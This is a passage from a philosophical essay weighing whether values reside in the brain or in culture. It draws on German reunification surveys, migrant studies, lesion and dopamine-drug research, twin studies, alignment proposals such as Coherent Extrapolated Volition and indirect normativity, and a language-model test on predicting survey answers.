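| Families | 0.420 | 0.060 | 35.0 | 72% |
| The old | 0.426 | 0.143 | 14.9 | 58% |
| People needing care | 0.371 | 0.176 | 10.5 | 57% |

By 1997, seven years had already passed since reunification, so the whole process would take 17.5 to 42 years. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimate roughly 20 to 40 years, or one to two generations.

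They pointed out that this assumes the gaps shrink by the same amount each year, and the last column of the table shows that they didn't. Four of the five gaps should have closed before interviewers repeated the questions in 2017, but none had. A steady percentage decline doesn't fit much better. The gap over the sick shrank by 37 percent between 1997 and 2002, and at that rate only 16 percent of the 1997 gap would have been left in 2017.

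The early convergence came partly from older East Germans dying and younger ones taking their place in the survey. It was about a third smaller among people who answered in both 1997 and 2002, so roughly two thirds of it came from individuals changing their minds. Among the 2,327 people who answered in 1997, 2002 and 2017, the gap didn't narrow significantly on any question between 2002 and 2017, and nearly all the further convergence came from younger generations replacing older ones. West Germans had changed too, and wanted more from the state than before.

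This looks like a mixture of Petra and Jens. Some of the views East Germans held in 1997 changed within five years, and the rest barely changed in the next fifteen. Nobody asked them these questions in 1990, so we can't tell how much their views had already changed by 1997.

Some people who never lived in East Germany share its attitudes. Among Germans born in the 1990s, those with at least one parent from the East were more likely to favour state provision for families and old people. Whether they were born in the East themselves made no clear difference. The comparison included fewer than 900 people, and the other three questions showed no reliable gap. These young people were born after East Germany collapsed, so they probably learned the attitudes from their parents, whose answers predicted theirs well.

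### Poverty and flight

Self-interest explains part of the gap between East and West Germans in support for state provision, but apparently not most of it. East Germans stood to gain more from state provision, since average income in the East was about 80 percent of the Western figure and unemployment was twice as high. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln had already allowed for each household's income, and when they also allowed for the money each region received from the rest of the country, the gap shrank by about a quarter on average.

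The gap between East and West Germans may also have lasted partly because their living conditions still differ. East Germans got West German laws in 1990, but their living conditions never fully caught up. DW's *German reunification* (2026) describes differences in wealth and in access to leading positions that persist after 36 years. Some of what looks like the lasting influence of life in East Germany may therefore be a response to present conditions.

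Some differences between East and West Germans arose after 1990. Schulz and Ziller (2026), in *Von der ökonomischen Teilhabefrage zur Identitätsfrage*, studied East Germans who view reunification negatively. In the late 1990s, this view was associated mainly with complaints about economic inequality, but since 2018 it has been associated with opposition to immigration. A survey that measured only approval of reunification could show the same discontent in both periods without showing that the reasons for it had changed.

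A more basic objection is that the two populations were different from the start. *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Becker, Mergele and Woessmann, 2020) shows that many social and economic statistics already differed across the later border before the Second World War. It also shows that a fifth of the East's population fled West before the Wall went up in 1961, and that those who fled were not a random sample. If people who disliked state control were the most likely to leave, those who stayed would have favoured it even without forty years of Communism.

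Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln had answered that if flight explained the whole gap, the gap should have stayed the same size in each person, but it had shrunk. This answer is weaker now than it was in 2006, because the gap has nearly stopped shrinking. The differences by age are stronger evidence. Germans born between 1946 and 1960 were at most fifteen when the Wall went up, and those born between 1961 and 1975 were infants or not yet born, so hardly anyone in either group had decided for themselves whether to flee. Yet the gap between East and West was wider in the older group on all five questions. Longer experience of Communism would explain that, though the older group may also have suffered more from the unemployment that followed reunification.

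About 7 percent of the East Germans in the survey had moved to the West. Those who stayed differed from West Germans at least twice as much as the movers did. The movers may have adapted to their new neighbours, or they may have wanted less from the state all along. They were also eleven years younger on average.

Mothers' working lives show the same persistence in behaviour as well as in what people tell interviewers. East Germany strongly encouraged mothers to work full-time, while West Germany favoured a male breadwinner. East German women who moved west after reunification returned to work sooner after having a child than their West German colleagues and worked longer hours, even after many years there. West German women who moved east kept much less of the pattern they had grown up with. If upbringing alone explained these patterns, they should have lasted equally well in both directions,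 so opportunities in the new place, such as a nursery near work, presumably mattered too.

### A third of the difference travels

Germany is only one country, and it is hard to know which part of life in the East shaped people's attitudes. Luttmer and Singhal (2011) studied 6,249 migrants who had been born in one of 32 mostly European countries and lived in another. Between 2002 and 2007, interviewers had asked the migrants how strongly they agreed that the government should reduce differences in income, and Luttmer and Singhal scored the answers from 1 to 5. They then tested whether migrants' answers correlated with the average answer in their birth country. They compared migrants living in the same country so that they would not mistake the effect of its institutions for the influence of the migrants' birth countries.

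Two women in Vienna might be alike in age, income, schooling and so on, but come from countries where the average answers are 3 and 4. The woman from the second country will, on average, give an answer 0.34 points higher, so about a third of the difference between the countries remains between the women.

Luttmer and Singhal found that this effect was about as large as that of household income, but it is little help in predicting any one migrant's answers. A set of personal circumstances and the country of residence together accounted for 10.0 percent of the variance in migrants' answers. Adding the opinion and the average income in the country of birth raised this only to 10.6 percent.

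The influence of the birth country was weaker among migrants who had been away longer. It was 0.48 for those who had spent up to twenty years in their new country and 0.26 for those who had spent more. For people born in the new country to at least one migrant parent, the influence of the parents' countries of birth was 0.23.

These three numbers come from different people, so they don't track the same migrants over time. Migrants who go home drop out of the long-stay group. Opinion in the old country may also have changed since a migrant left it in 1970, which would weaken the match with present opinion there even if the migrant hadn't changed. It is therefore less certain that the match weakens over time than that it persists.

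### Who migrates, and what they stand to gain

People choose where to move, so the match might reflect who migrates rather than what they learned at home. But if people who like redistribution choose countries that have a lot of it, migrants will resemble their new neighbours more than they otherwise would, and 0.34 will underestimate the old country's influence.

Selection by economic prospects is a more serious problem. If the people who leave certain countries are the ones who expect to need benefits, they will favour redistribution out of self-interest. Luttmer and Singhal added hundreds of further controls, including occupation, industry, region and parents' schooling, and the figure only fell from 0.34 to 0.29. They concede that migrants could still differ in unrecorded ways. The second generation is useful because they never chose to migrate, though they may have inherited some of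 their parents' economic prospects along with their opinions.

Migrants from countries that favour redistribution were more likely to vote for parties whose native-born supporters favour it too. A national habit of agreeing strongly with interviewers might explain migrants' survey answers, but it wouldn't affect a secret ballot. Migrants might also be slow to notice how their new country works, though twenty years is a long time to go without noticing.

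### Culture in the luggage

These studies would show most clearly which values people store in their brains if migrants left their old surroundings behind, but many bring much of those surroundings with them. A family can keep speaking its language at home, follow news from its old country and worship with people from the same town. If Jens moved from Leipzig to Munich with his workmates, he could still hear what he heard in Leipzig.

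Luttmer and Singhal's figures suggest that this matters a great deal. They divided migrants by the share of the new country's population that came from the same birth country. The influence of the birth country was 0.68 in the larger communities and 0.19 in the smaller ones. It was also stronger among people who spoke a minority language at home (0.48 against 0.28), though that difference could be due to chance. Adjusting for migrants' attendance at religious services, citizenship and voting barely changed the main result, so congregations may matter less than families and neighbours.

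The contrast between 0.68 and 0.19 is the best evidence in either study that surroundings sustain political attitudes. It isn't conclusive, because people attached to the old country's ways may prefer to live among many compatriots. And since 0.19 is still above zero, some of the old opinion lasts even where few people nearby share it, as it would in Petra.

Established residents can also learn values from newcomers. *The Seeds of Ideology* uses census records and election surveys to link historical immigration to the United States with a stronger desire for generous government spending there today. The immigrants who brought that attitude a century ago have died, so a value can last far longer than any brain that holds it, as long as people keep passing it on.

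### Learning under a new law

The persistence of East German attitudes counts against the idea that people's values merely reflect their current institutions. East Germany's institutions ended in 1990, but in 2017 people who had lived under them still wanted more from the state than West Germans did. Much of that attitude must have been in the people themselves, though their families and the region's lasting poverty contributed. Internalists would expect this, and so would externalists who think a person's past surroundings help fix the content of their values, because East Germans share both a type of brain and a past.

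The slow convergence shows that, over the years, people's surroundings affect what they want. Internalists can describe this as learning, which changes people's values by changing their brains. That explanation is enough to account for both the German and the migrant figures.

An externalist could claim that, for some people, the content of a value changed overnight, as Maya's might if her parish revised its book while she slept. If Petra wanted old people to get what they were entitled to, and meant by this whatever her country's law granted them, then what she wanted changed with the law. But if she later read the new pension rules and protested that they cheated her mother, then the law had never determined what she wanted. Many East Germans kept judging the new arrangements by a standard they had held before reunification, which suggests that they were not deferring to the new state on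 this question.

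## Injury, drugs and genes that change what people value

Unlike migration, a brain injury changes a person's brain while their family, job and country stay the same. If the person's values then change, the brain must have contributed something to them. Drugs can also change values, sometimes reversibly. Injuries and drugs are the best evidence that values are in the brain, though people often conclude too much from it.

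### Six patients and a runaway boxcar

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex is the lower middle part of the front of the brain. People with damage to both sides of it usually keep their intelligence and can still state their society's rules, but they feel much less compassion, shame and guilt. Koenigs, Young and colleagues tested six such patients to find out whether emotions help produce moral judgements or only follow from them (*Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, 2007).

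All six had suffered the damage as adults, four from a burst artery and two from surgery to remove a tumour. The comparison groups were twelve people with damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve with none. Everyone read 50 short scenarios and said whether they would take a given action to bring about a given result. Eighteen scenarios had nothing to do with morality. Eleven were "impersonal" dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. The other 21 were "personal", such as whether to push someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

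The patients answered the non-moral and impersonal scenarios much as everyone else did. They also agreed with the others on the eight personal scenarios that nearly everyone found easy. For example, all six patients refused to abandon a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. In the other 13 personal scenarios, a terrible act would prevent a greater harm. In one, smothering one's own baby would save several people. The patients were more willing to act in all 13. Their odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the people with other brain damage. If 30 percent of healthy people would say yes to a dilemma, an odds ratio of 4.7 means that about 67 percent of the patients would.

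Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on rules they still knew, such as doing the most good and not harming anyone. These two rules lead to the same answer about the abandoned baby but conflict about the smothered one. In that second case, most people's horror at the act counts heavily against it, but the patients felt little horror.

When patients with this damage played the ultimatum game for real money, they refused unfair offers more often than other people did. A utilitarian, who thinks the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, would accept those offers, so it would be too simple to say that the injury had turned patients into utilitarians. Koenigs and colleagues attribute the refusals to poorly controlled anger. The dilemmas were also hypothetical, and *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that nobody knows what the patients would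 have done in a real emergency. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, such patients neglect intentions too, so they judge a failed attempt to hurt someone mainly by its outcome.

Damage to the hippocampus, which people need for forming memories and imagining scenes, has the opposite effect on responses to these dilemmas. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that patients with this damage tended to reject any act that would harm even one person, and that the dilemmas aroused them more than they aroused healthy people. The patients more likely pictured the situations differently than lost a concern for the greater number stored in the hippocampus. Ventromedial damage may likewise have removed something that goes into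 a moral judgement, such as horror, without removing any stored principle.

Researchers also disagree about what the damaged tissue does. A well-known theory of moral judgement contrasts quick emotion with slower reasoning and assigns them to different brain regions. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* describes the objection that the six patients' injuries included a region the theory had linked to utilitarian decisions. If that region did what the theory claimed, damage to it should have made utilitarian answers less common.

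### Gambling on prescription

Parkinson's disease destroys brain cells that make dopamine, a chemical involved in movement and reward. Doctors treat it with levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, or with dopamine agonists, which imitate dopamine. Some patients on these drugs start to gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex to a ruinous extent. Doctors call these behaviours impulse control disorders.

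In 2010 Daniel Weintraub and colleagues published a survey of 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada. NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* notes that a drug manufacturer supported the study, and that the researchers picked patients at random from those attending specialist clinics. Interviewers found a current disorder in 17.1 percent of patients taking an agonist and 6.9 percent of the rest. *Impulsive and Compulsive Behaviors in Parkinson’s Disease* gives the rates by treatment:

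| Treatment | Patients with a disorder |
|---|---|
| Agonist and levodopa | 17.7% |
| Agonist without levodopa | 14.0% |
| Levodopa without an agonist | 7.2% |

*Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* (Gatto and Aldinio, 2019) reports that about 5 percent of all the patients had a gambling problem. Weintraub's survey had no healthy comparison group, and doctors had chosen each patient's drugs, so patients on agonists may have differed from the rest in other ways. But later studies support its findings. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) found disorders in 15.4 percent of 253 patients on agonists in Luxembourg and 6.9 percent of 217 patients not on them. A French study that followed 411 patients found that about 46 percent developed a disorder within five years.

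The disease alone probably doesn't cause these problems, since newly diagnosed patients have about as many of them as healthy people. Agonists can also cause gambling in people who take them for pituitary tumours, even at lower doses. *Cabergoline-Induced Gambling Causing Increased Adrenal Crisis Episodes* reports that the symptoms often disappear quickly when the patient reduces the dose or stops taking the drug. The gambling can start and stop with the drug while the patient's home and friends stay the same.

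### Wanting more, or resisting less?

Suppose Walter, a retired teacher who always thought gambling a waste of money, starts taking a dopamine agonist and is soon at the casino every night. If he hates what he is doing and begs his wife to hide his bank card, he has lost some self-control but his values haven't changed. If he instead decides that he used to be dull, defends his new life to his friends and resents his wife's interference, he has come to value something he didn't value before. The usual definition of these disorders, a failure to resist an impulse, fits the first case much better than the second.

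Laboratory studies suggest that affected patients want rewards more. There is less evidence that their self-control is weak. *Motivational and myopic mechanisms underlying dopamine medication-induced impulsive-compulsive behaviors in Parkinson's disease* (Dawson, Ortelli and colleagues, 2023) compared 24 patients who had such behaviours with 28 who didn't. In each of 55 trials, patients chose between an easy task and a hard one that could pay more. Those with the behaviours chose the hard task 11.4 times on average, and the others 6.8 times. An earlier review by some of the same researchers had found negligible evidence that affected patients had impaired cognitive control. Marín-Lahoz, Pagonabarraga and colleagues (2018), in *Parkinson's Disease*, likewise concluded that impulsivity makes the disorders more severe but doesn't cause them.

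Affected patients also tended to care less about rewards that they would have to wait for. Dawson and colleagues measured this with the formula

V = A/(1 + kD),

where V is the immediate sum that a person finds as attractive as an amount A after a delay D. A higher k means more impatience. If k is 0.01 per day, $100 in thirty days is worth about $77 now, and if k is 0.05 it is worth only $40. A change in k could empty Walter's savings account without changing his opinion of gambling.

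Some patients may have been unusually sensitive to reward before they had any symptoms. In *Dopamine and reward hypersensitivity in Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorder* (2020), Drew, Muhammed and colleagues offered people up to 50 pence for moving their eyes quickly to a target and measured how much their pupils widened in anticipation. After a night without medication, the response to larger rewards was just as strong in 23 patients with a history of impulse control disorders, but weaker in 26 other patients. Among those 26, a stronger response predicted who might develop a disorder later. So the drug level at the time can't be the whole explanation, though one night may be too short to undo the effects of years of treatment.

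We can't distinguish the two Walters with any of these measurements, because a man can work hard for a reward while despising himself for wanting it. *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson’s disease* cites evidence that few patients mention these problems unless asked. The first Walter would keep quiet out of shame and the second because he saw no problem, so their silence wouldn't distinguish them either. We would have to ask patients whether they approve of the new behaviour, and ask again after they stop the drug.

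Patients' surroundings also affect what they do. Gatto and Aldinio report that living in the United States may itself have been a risk factor in Weintraub's survey. The drug seems to make patients want rewards more strongly, but whether they pursue slot machines or some other reward presumably depends on what they already like and what is for sale nearby.

### What twin studies measure

Genes also influence values, and researchers usually estimate how much by comparing twins. Identical twins have almost exactly the same genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. Suppose answers to a political questionnaire have a correlation of 0.6 between identical twins and 0.4 between fraternal twins. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar conditions, the simplest estimate of heritability is twice the difference:

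2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4.

Genetic differences account for 40 percent of the variance in the answers. Growing up in the same family accounts for another 20 percent, and together they produce the 0.6 correlation between identical twins. The remaining 40 percent comes from measurement error and from experiences that twins don't share.

A 2021 review put the heritability of political values at about 40 percent. Twin studies have also found some heritability for religiosity, moral intuitions and vegetarianism. A 2015 analysis of 17,804 human traits, using data on more than 14 million pairs of twins, found an average heritability of 49 percent and that growing up in the same family usually had little effect.

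A heritability of 40 percent means that genetic differences account for 40 percent of the variation in political outlook among people in one population at one time, not that 40 percent of Maya's outlook came from her genes. Humans have two legs because of their genes, but the heritability of having two legs is close to zero, because most people with fewer have lost one to accident or disease. Heritability can also change without any genetic change. A study might find support for state pensions more heritable among West Germans alone than among all Germans, because having lived under two different states adds to the differences among all Germans.

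The estimates also depend on assumptions. If parents and friends treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, and this affects their politics, the estimate of genetic influence will be too high. If people marry those who share their politics, fraternal twins will be more alike genetically than the method assumes, and the estimate will be too low. Genes can also affect politics through a person's surroundings. For example, a girl whose genes make her restless may leave her village for a city and pick up her politics there.

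The heritability of values supports neither internalists nor externalists, because both accept that genes affect values by helping to build the brain. Identical twins can't stand in for Putnam's duplicates, because their experiences give them different brains.

### Could genes specify a fear of death?

In 2022 a researcher on AI alignment argued that genes can't directly give people most of their values. To make people fear death directly, the genome would have to build a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about death and responds with fear. But people learn the concept of death, and different brains may store it in different cells. The genes were in place before this learning, so they can't specify which cells will store the concept.

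Genes can more easily make use of what comes in through the senses. The nerve cells of the eye are in predictable places, so a genome could wire them to a crude detector for babies' faces and make the sight pleasant. It is much harder to predict where the brain will store thoughts about one's family or about being cheated. People born blind use parts of their brains very differently, so a circuit wired to the usual location for the concept of a person would miss it in them, yet they care about others too. The researcher concluded that genes provide a few simple rewards and a system for learning, and that people acquire the rest.

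An evolutionary psychologist replied that evolution can shape brains without any mechanism for inspecting the result. Different genes build slightly different brains, and the genes that build more successful ones spread. Spines and retinas evolved the same way. The psychologist also pointed out that many abstract values are heritable, and that the heritability of psychological traits often rises as children grow up, even though one might expect experience to matter more with age.

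The spine is a poor comparison because vertebrae form in much the same place in every embryo and nobody has to learn them. But genes can get around the address problem. A newly hatched gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees, usually its mother, and so learns what she looks like. Its genes supply only a rough detector that works at the right age. Genes can also use systems that regulated bodies long before large brains evolved. They can make people look for food without defining what food is, by making hunger unpleasant and eating a relief.

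Abstract values can be moderately heritable even if people have to learn every concept in them, so their heritability doesn't refute the argument. Economic opinions are heritable, for example, but income tax is far too recent for evolution to have given anyone a view on it. Genes that make someone more anxious, say, could affect which tax policies that person likes once other people have explained what a tax is.

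### Values made of words

Another writer, with a background in neuroscience and machine learning, holds that human values are mainly concepts people learn through language. On this account, the cortex, the brain's outer layer, learns by predicting what the person will see and hear. Children hear a lot of talk about what is good and bad, so they form concepts such as honesty and loyalty. The brain stores concepts as if on a map, where concepts that people often mention together are close to one another. An older brain system, which learns from rewards, attaches good or bad feelings to places on the map, and these feelings spread to nearby concepts.

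This would explain why political opinions come in bundles. A person who likes one policy and keeps hearing praise for it alongside another will start to like both, even if neither gives any reason to support the other. The account also explains why a conversation can change someone's values. When people are well fed and safe, their bodily needs rarely determine what they do, so they ask themselves what they should do and answer with the concepts they have learned.

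One critic objected that bodily drives remain active even in comfortable lives, because evolution had to make people seek status and mates as well as food. These drives, the critic argued, influence what the cortex learns. Another commenter gave the example of babies, who stare at faces long before they have any use for them. The first critic also suspected that some verbal values redirect an older drive, such as compassion, towards whichever cause spreads best. The writer accepted that status is rewarding in itself, but replied that people pursue it by doing what their own society admires. That seems right about status, but it means that language directs the drive without supplying its strength.

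The six patients with ventromedial damage are also evidence against a purely verbal account of values. They could still state moral rules but answered the hardest dilemmas differently. If values are concepts with feelings attached, as in the writer's fuller account, the injury may have spared the concepts and weakened the feelings.

This account gives culture a very large role, but internalists can accept it because it treats culture as a cause of what the cortex holds. Externalists can also accept it if the feelings and associations attached to a word like "loyalty" work as a pointer, as the name of Otto's hard drive does.

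### Does the body have values?

The evolutionary psychologist who rejected the argument about the genome also believes that bodies have values. Organisms without nerve cells seek food and avoid danger, and a human body regulates its temperature and blood sugar without the person consciously deciding to. If these count as values, some of a person's values are in the body but outside the brain.

To allow for this, let K be the state of the rest of the body. A bodily internalist would say that

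V(B,K,E) = V(B,K,E′)

for any surroundings E and E′, but that a difference in K could change someone's values even if B stayed the same.

Suppose Maya is slightly short of iron and her brain hasn't yet responded. Her gut may already be absorbing more iron from her food. It would be odd to say she values iron, because she doesn't care about it or judge anything by it. If the shortage later makes her crave ice, as it does in some people, her brain has changed too. Iron is good for her whether or not she values it, so what the body regulates seems closer to a person's needs than to their values, at least if a value is something the person cares about.

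Even if the body's needs count as values, that is no reason to place values in culture. Bodily internalists, like ordinary internalists, deny that Maya's parish helps to determine what she values.

### Damage to the reader

A change to the brain can change a person's values even if the brain doesn't contain them, though people often take such changes as proof that it does. Otto's brain contains only the name of the drive, K7, where he saved his goal of protecting the oaks. Suppose a small stroke makes him remember the name as K1, and the file on K1 is about butterflies. His brain now points to a different goal, though it never contained anything about oaks or butterflies. In symbols, the stroke replaced his method t with t′, so t′(E) differs from t(E) while E stays the same.

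Lesions and drugs change the brain but not the surroundings, so studying their effects can show only that the brain contributes to values, no matter how many patients are examined. Externalists already accept that it does.

The evidence does rule out the extreme view that culture determines a person's values regardless of their brain. It also makes some externalist accounts implausible. Walter's neighbours didn't change their minds about gambling when he began taking his pills, so their opinions can't explain why he started to gamble. And if all his values were stored outside his brain, like Otto's file, with only their names inside it, it would be surprising for one drug to push so many patients towards the same few pleasures.

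### What would help the internalist

A more selective injury would be better evidence that the brain stores particular values. Suppose Maya had a stroke and stopped caring about her father, but still recognised him, loved her brother and could explain what daughters owe their parents. The stroke would seem to have removed one value and left her general ability to care about people intact. This still wouldn't prove internalism, since a reader can also lose the ability to read one particular word.

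Internalists would gain more if scientists could read values from a brain without knowing anything about its owner's surroundings. Ordinary cases would be too easy a test, since Maya could tell them that she loves her father. The important test would be someone like Ines, who wants to be a fair judge but is wrong about what fairness requires. Suppose a scan found her mistaken rule. If she said after being corrected that this rule was all she had ever wanted, her brain would have contained the whole value. But if she said she had always wanted to be fair and had misunderstood what that meant, the scan would have missed something, unless it had also found a standard of her own by which the rule was wrong.

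Scientists could also try to create a value. If they gave two people from different communities the same new pattern of brain activity, and both came to care about the same thing in the same detail, the pattern would probably be enough to determine what a person values. The test would have to give both people the same corrections, though, because people who want whatever their own community calls fair may agree until someone tells them what it calls fair.

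An interview study would be much easier to run. Researchers could ask people about values they hold strongly, then show them that the accepted standard in their community differs from what they thought. Many might answer like Ruth, who wouldn't give up her idea of a fair jury just because other lawyers disagreed. If nearly everyone answered this way about nearly everything, communities would determine few values, and most of those would be like the builder's wish to follow his guild's rules.

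## Specifying human values for a machine

Anyone who wants to build a machine that acts on human values has to decide what to copy into it, so proposals for such machines are a practical test of where values are. If a machine could act on human values without error using only brain scans, that would support internalism. If it also needed books, institutions or other people, externalism might be right, although the machine might need them only to learn how to satisfy values that are entirely in the brain.

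### What people would want if they had grown up together

The best-known proposal is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004). It starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knew this and handed him box A would do what he asked without helping him. Fred's decision is box A, but Yudkowsky says his volition is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

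Yudkowsky wanted a machine to work out the volition of all humanity on much harder questions, meaning what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The machine would then act where those wishes agreed. A strong, clear wish of 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak, confused wish of 60 percent, so this isn't a majority vote. The machine would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

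The inputs are a readout of each person's brain, or an approximate model of each mind, and whatever else the machine knows, such as which box holds the diamond. Culture isn't a separate input, but the machine has to predict how people would influence one another as they grew wiser. Yudkowsky rejects asking what each person would become if they made all their decisions alone in a padded cell, partly because company helps make people kinder.

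The machine could go wrong with an infant if it left other people out. A six-month-old's mind doesn't contain the idea that babies should grow into ordinary adults, which Yudkowsky says is found only in genes and parents. A machine that extrapolated only from the infant's mind might produce something very clever that never became human in the usual sense. But this shows only that people need others to develop adult values, which internalists accept.

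The condition that people "knew more" is more useful to externalists. A scan of the brain of Ines, the new magistrate, would show that she thinks a fair judge may telephone witnesses. If the machine predicted what she would think after hearing what her colleague knows, it would find that she corrects herself. To make that prediction, it would need access to the other lawyers as well as to Ines.

One questioner worried that the majority might vote away a right that a minority considered inalienable. Yudkowsky replied that the machine would have to ask people about such rights, because their sense that a right is inalienable "isn't recorded anywhere else". This is close to collective internalism, the view that everyone's brains together determine what people value. On that view, a written bill of rights would matter only if people cared about its contents. Externalists can accept that too,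 since they think a forgotten page matters only to someone whose values refer to it.

### Alone with an unlimited computer

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, described a version of indirect normativity, Nick Bostrom's name for giving a machine a way of finding its goal instead of stating the goal. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* explains that Christiano's version has two inputs: a mathematical model of one person's brain and a simulated environment where that person can spend centuries thinking about what is good. The machine's goal is whatever utility function the person finally chooses.

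The machine would try to work out what the person would conclude, without anyone having to run the simulation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the definition to "the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)", which specifies an exact number that is very hard to compute but that a mathematician might estimate. Christiano didn't think this was an adequate way to control AI, but he believed it was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results.

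A reader of *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, Christiano's forum post about the idea, objected that someone locked in a box to answer a moral question might become mentally ill or answer wrongly out of spite. Christiano replied that the person would have unlimited computing power and would probably begin by creating pleasant surroundings and a community. Its members could be copies of the person, emulations of other people, or people from simulated worlds like Earth. So the simulated person would have to create the society that the inputs leave out.

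Another reader thought this was far too much for one person, who would also have to keep their own values from drifting while doing it. Someone else pointed out that early choices about the surroundings could affect every later choice. Christiano also acknowledged that people who discovered they were hypothetical might change their minds about how much hypothetical people matter.

Even if the person manages all this, externalists can still say that a simulated Earth may not be the right one. Suppose the simulated person is the novice who vowed to live by a monastic rule. She could search for worlds that contain a nun with a brain exactly like hers, but the chapters of the rule that she hasn't read would forbid pens in some of those worlds and allow them in others. She couldn't work out from her brain alone which of these worlds she came from.

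A participant in the same discussion doubted that anyone could make a self-contained map of human value, and thought that "the process of making observations has to be part of the solution". The novice could allow for this by choosing a goal that tells the machine to read the rule in the real monastery. The simulation would then produce only a pointer to the rule, so the machine would still need the book.

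### Keeping the standards and leaving out the person

*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* criticizes Christiano's method for leaving all the hard work to simulated people. It suggests using neuroscience to learn how humans make decisions, then improving that decision procedure by its own criteria. June Ku has developed a detailed plan of this kind, whose inputs are unlimited computation and a complete causal model of the world, including every adult human brain.

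The machine first looks for a decision procedure that matches the causes and effects inside a person's brain, summarises their behaviour compactly and makes them look reasonably rational. It then uses Ku's theory of meaning to work out what the states in that procedure are about. Next it finds the standards the person uses to decide what to value. It simulates many ways the person's thinking might continue, and gives more weight to those that follow these standards well and don't turn the person into someone else.

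The result is one utility function for each brain. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* adds a final step that combines these functions using a social welfare function, a rule for turning many people's rankings into one. Other people's values enter the calculation only at this step. Ku compares the combined result to a centre of gravity.

A questioner asked whether this method neglects how strongly people's surroundings, especially their competition for status, influence their moral views. Ku replied that the method is meant to remove that influence when it distorts a person's values. A distortion is any change in values that doesn't come from following the person's own standards. Ku thinks simulating a whole person, as Christiano proposed, would preserve these distortions, and that the strange conditions of the simulation might slowly drive the person mad.

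By Ku's definition, Ines's change of mind is a distortion if she only wanted to impress her colleagues, but not if one of her standards is to listen to colleagues who know more about fairness. The definition is harder to apply when we don't know someone's standards. A critic observed that one person's bias may be another's taste, and Ku had little to add beyond the definition.

Ku's plan locates each person's standards in that person's brain, which looks internalist, but some standards can't be applied without information from outside the brain. If a builder's standard is to follow his guild's rules, the machine needs to have those rules. Ku's causal model covers the whole world, including the guild. If it covered only brains, the machine would have the rules that members remember but not those found only in the guild's rule book.

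### A sick apprentice

Suppose this builder's apprentice falls ill, and the builder tells a machine to pay whatever a good member of the guild would pay. The builder remembers that a master owes a sick apprentice some wages, and guesses that one week's is enough. The guild's rule book requires a master to pay for "a reasonable time". Experienced members all take that to mean six weeks, though nobody has written it down. How much the machine pays depends on whether we give it the builder's beliefs, the rule book, or the members' unwritten understanding.

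| Input | What the machine can find out | Wages it would pay |
|---|---|---|
| A scan of the builder's brain | He wants to follow the guild's rules and guesses that they require one week | One week, as a guess |
| The scan and a library | The rule requires "a reasonable time", and records of old disputes mention two to eight weeks | Between two and eight weeks |
| The whole society, including the builder | Experienced members agree on six weeks | Six weeks |

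A more detailed scan wouldn't help, because the builder doesn't know the answer. The library helps, but the last piece of information needed is in other people's heads. If the members had instead forgotten an exact figure that was in the book, the library would be more useful than all their brains together.

The same comparison would give a different result for Maya's love of her father. A scan of her brain would show almost everything about how she wants him to feel and what she would do for him. A library of medical books would help the machine look after him, but it wouldn't change what she wants for him.

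Internalists and externalists would still disagree about whether the machine learns part of what the builder values from the books and the other members, or only how to act on those values. The machine would pay six weeks' wages whichever side is right, so building it wouldn't settle the argument. But if an engineer took internalism to mean that a brain scan was enough, the resulting machine would underpay the apprentice.

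We would also need the scan of the builder's brain. Without it, a machine that knew everything else about the society would know what the guild, the church and the football club each required, but not which of them he cared about. In *How I think about alignment*, Linsefors thought that a person's genes and life history would improve a machine's first guesses but couldn't replace the brain, because some formative events leave no trace anywhere else. For example, the guild's archive might show when the builder joined, but not that he joined out of gratitude to a master who had nursed him through a fever.

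According to the forum comment that described an agent as a coalition of its later selves, a machine with humanity's extrapolated volition as a self-contained goal would need the content of modern civilization, including the people, in the definition of that goal. A corrigible agent would need only a short instruction to work out its goal from the world, and it would have a reason to preserve the people and records it was learning from.

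This is a good argument against expecting a short, self-contained statement of human values, but a weaker one for externalism, because the content of civilization includes everyone's brains. An internalist could say that the brains contain all the values and that the rest is information people would want when acting on those values.

### What language models learn from text

Language models learn to predict text without access to brains. If they can still identify what people value, then a lot of information about values must be available outside the brain.

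Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, tested this with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, trust, work, politics and so on. They turned its questions into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". A model read up to 200 of the statements a person had agreed with, then predicted which statements that person had chosen on 39 other questions. The test covered 800 people. These are the results for the simpler version of the task, which combined stronger and weaker forms of the same opinion:

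| How the prediction was made | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o, with no information about the person | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o, with only demographic facts such as income level | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o, with 200 of the person's other answers | 63.5% |
| The most common answer worldwide | 65.0% |
| The most common answer among people whose other answers were most similar | 73.7% |

None of the general-purpose models in the test did better than always guessing the world's most common answer. The best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 64.7 percent. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are much more capable. But the result for similar people doesn't depend on how good language models are. It shows that we can predict one person's answers fairly well from other people's if we know enough about that person to choose similar people.

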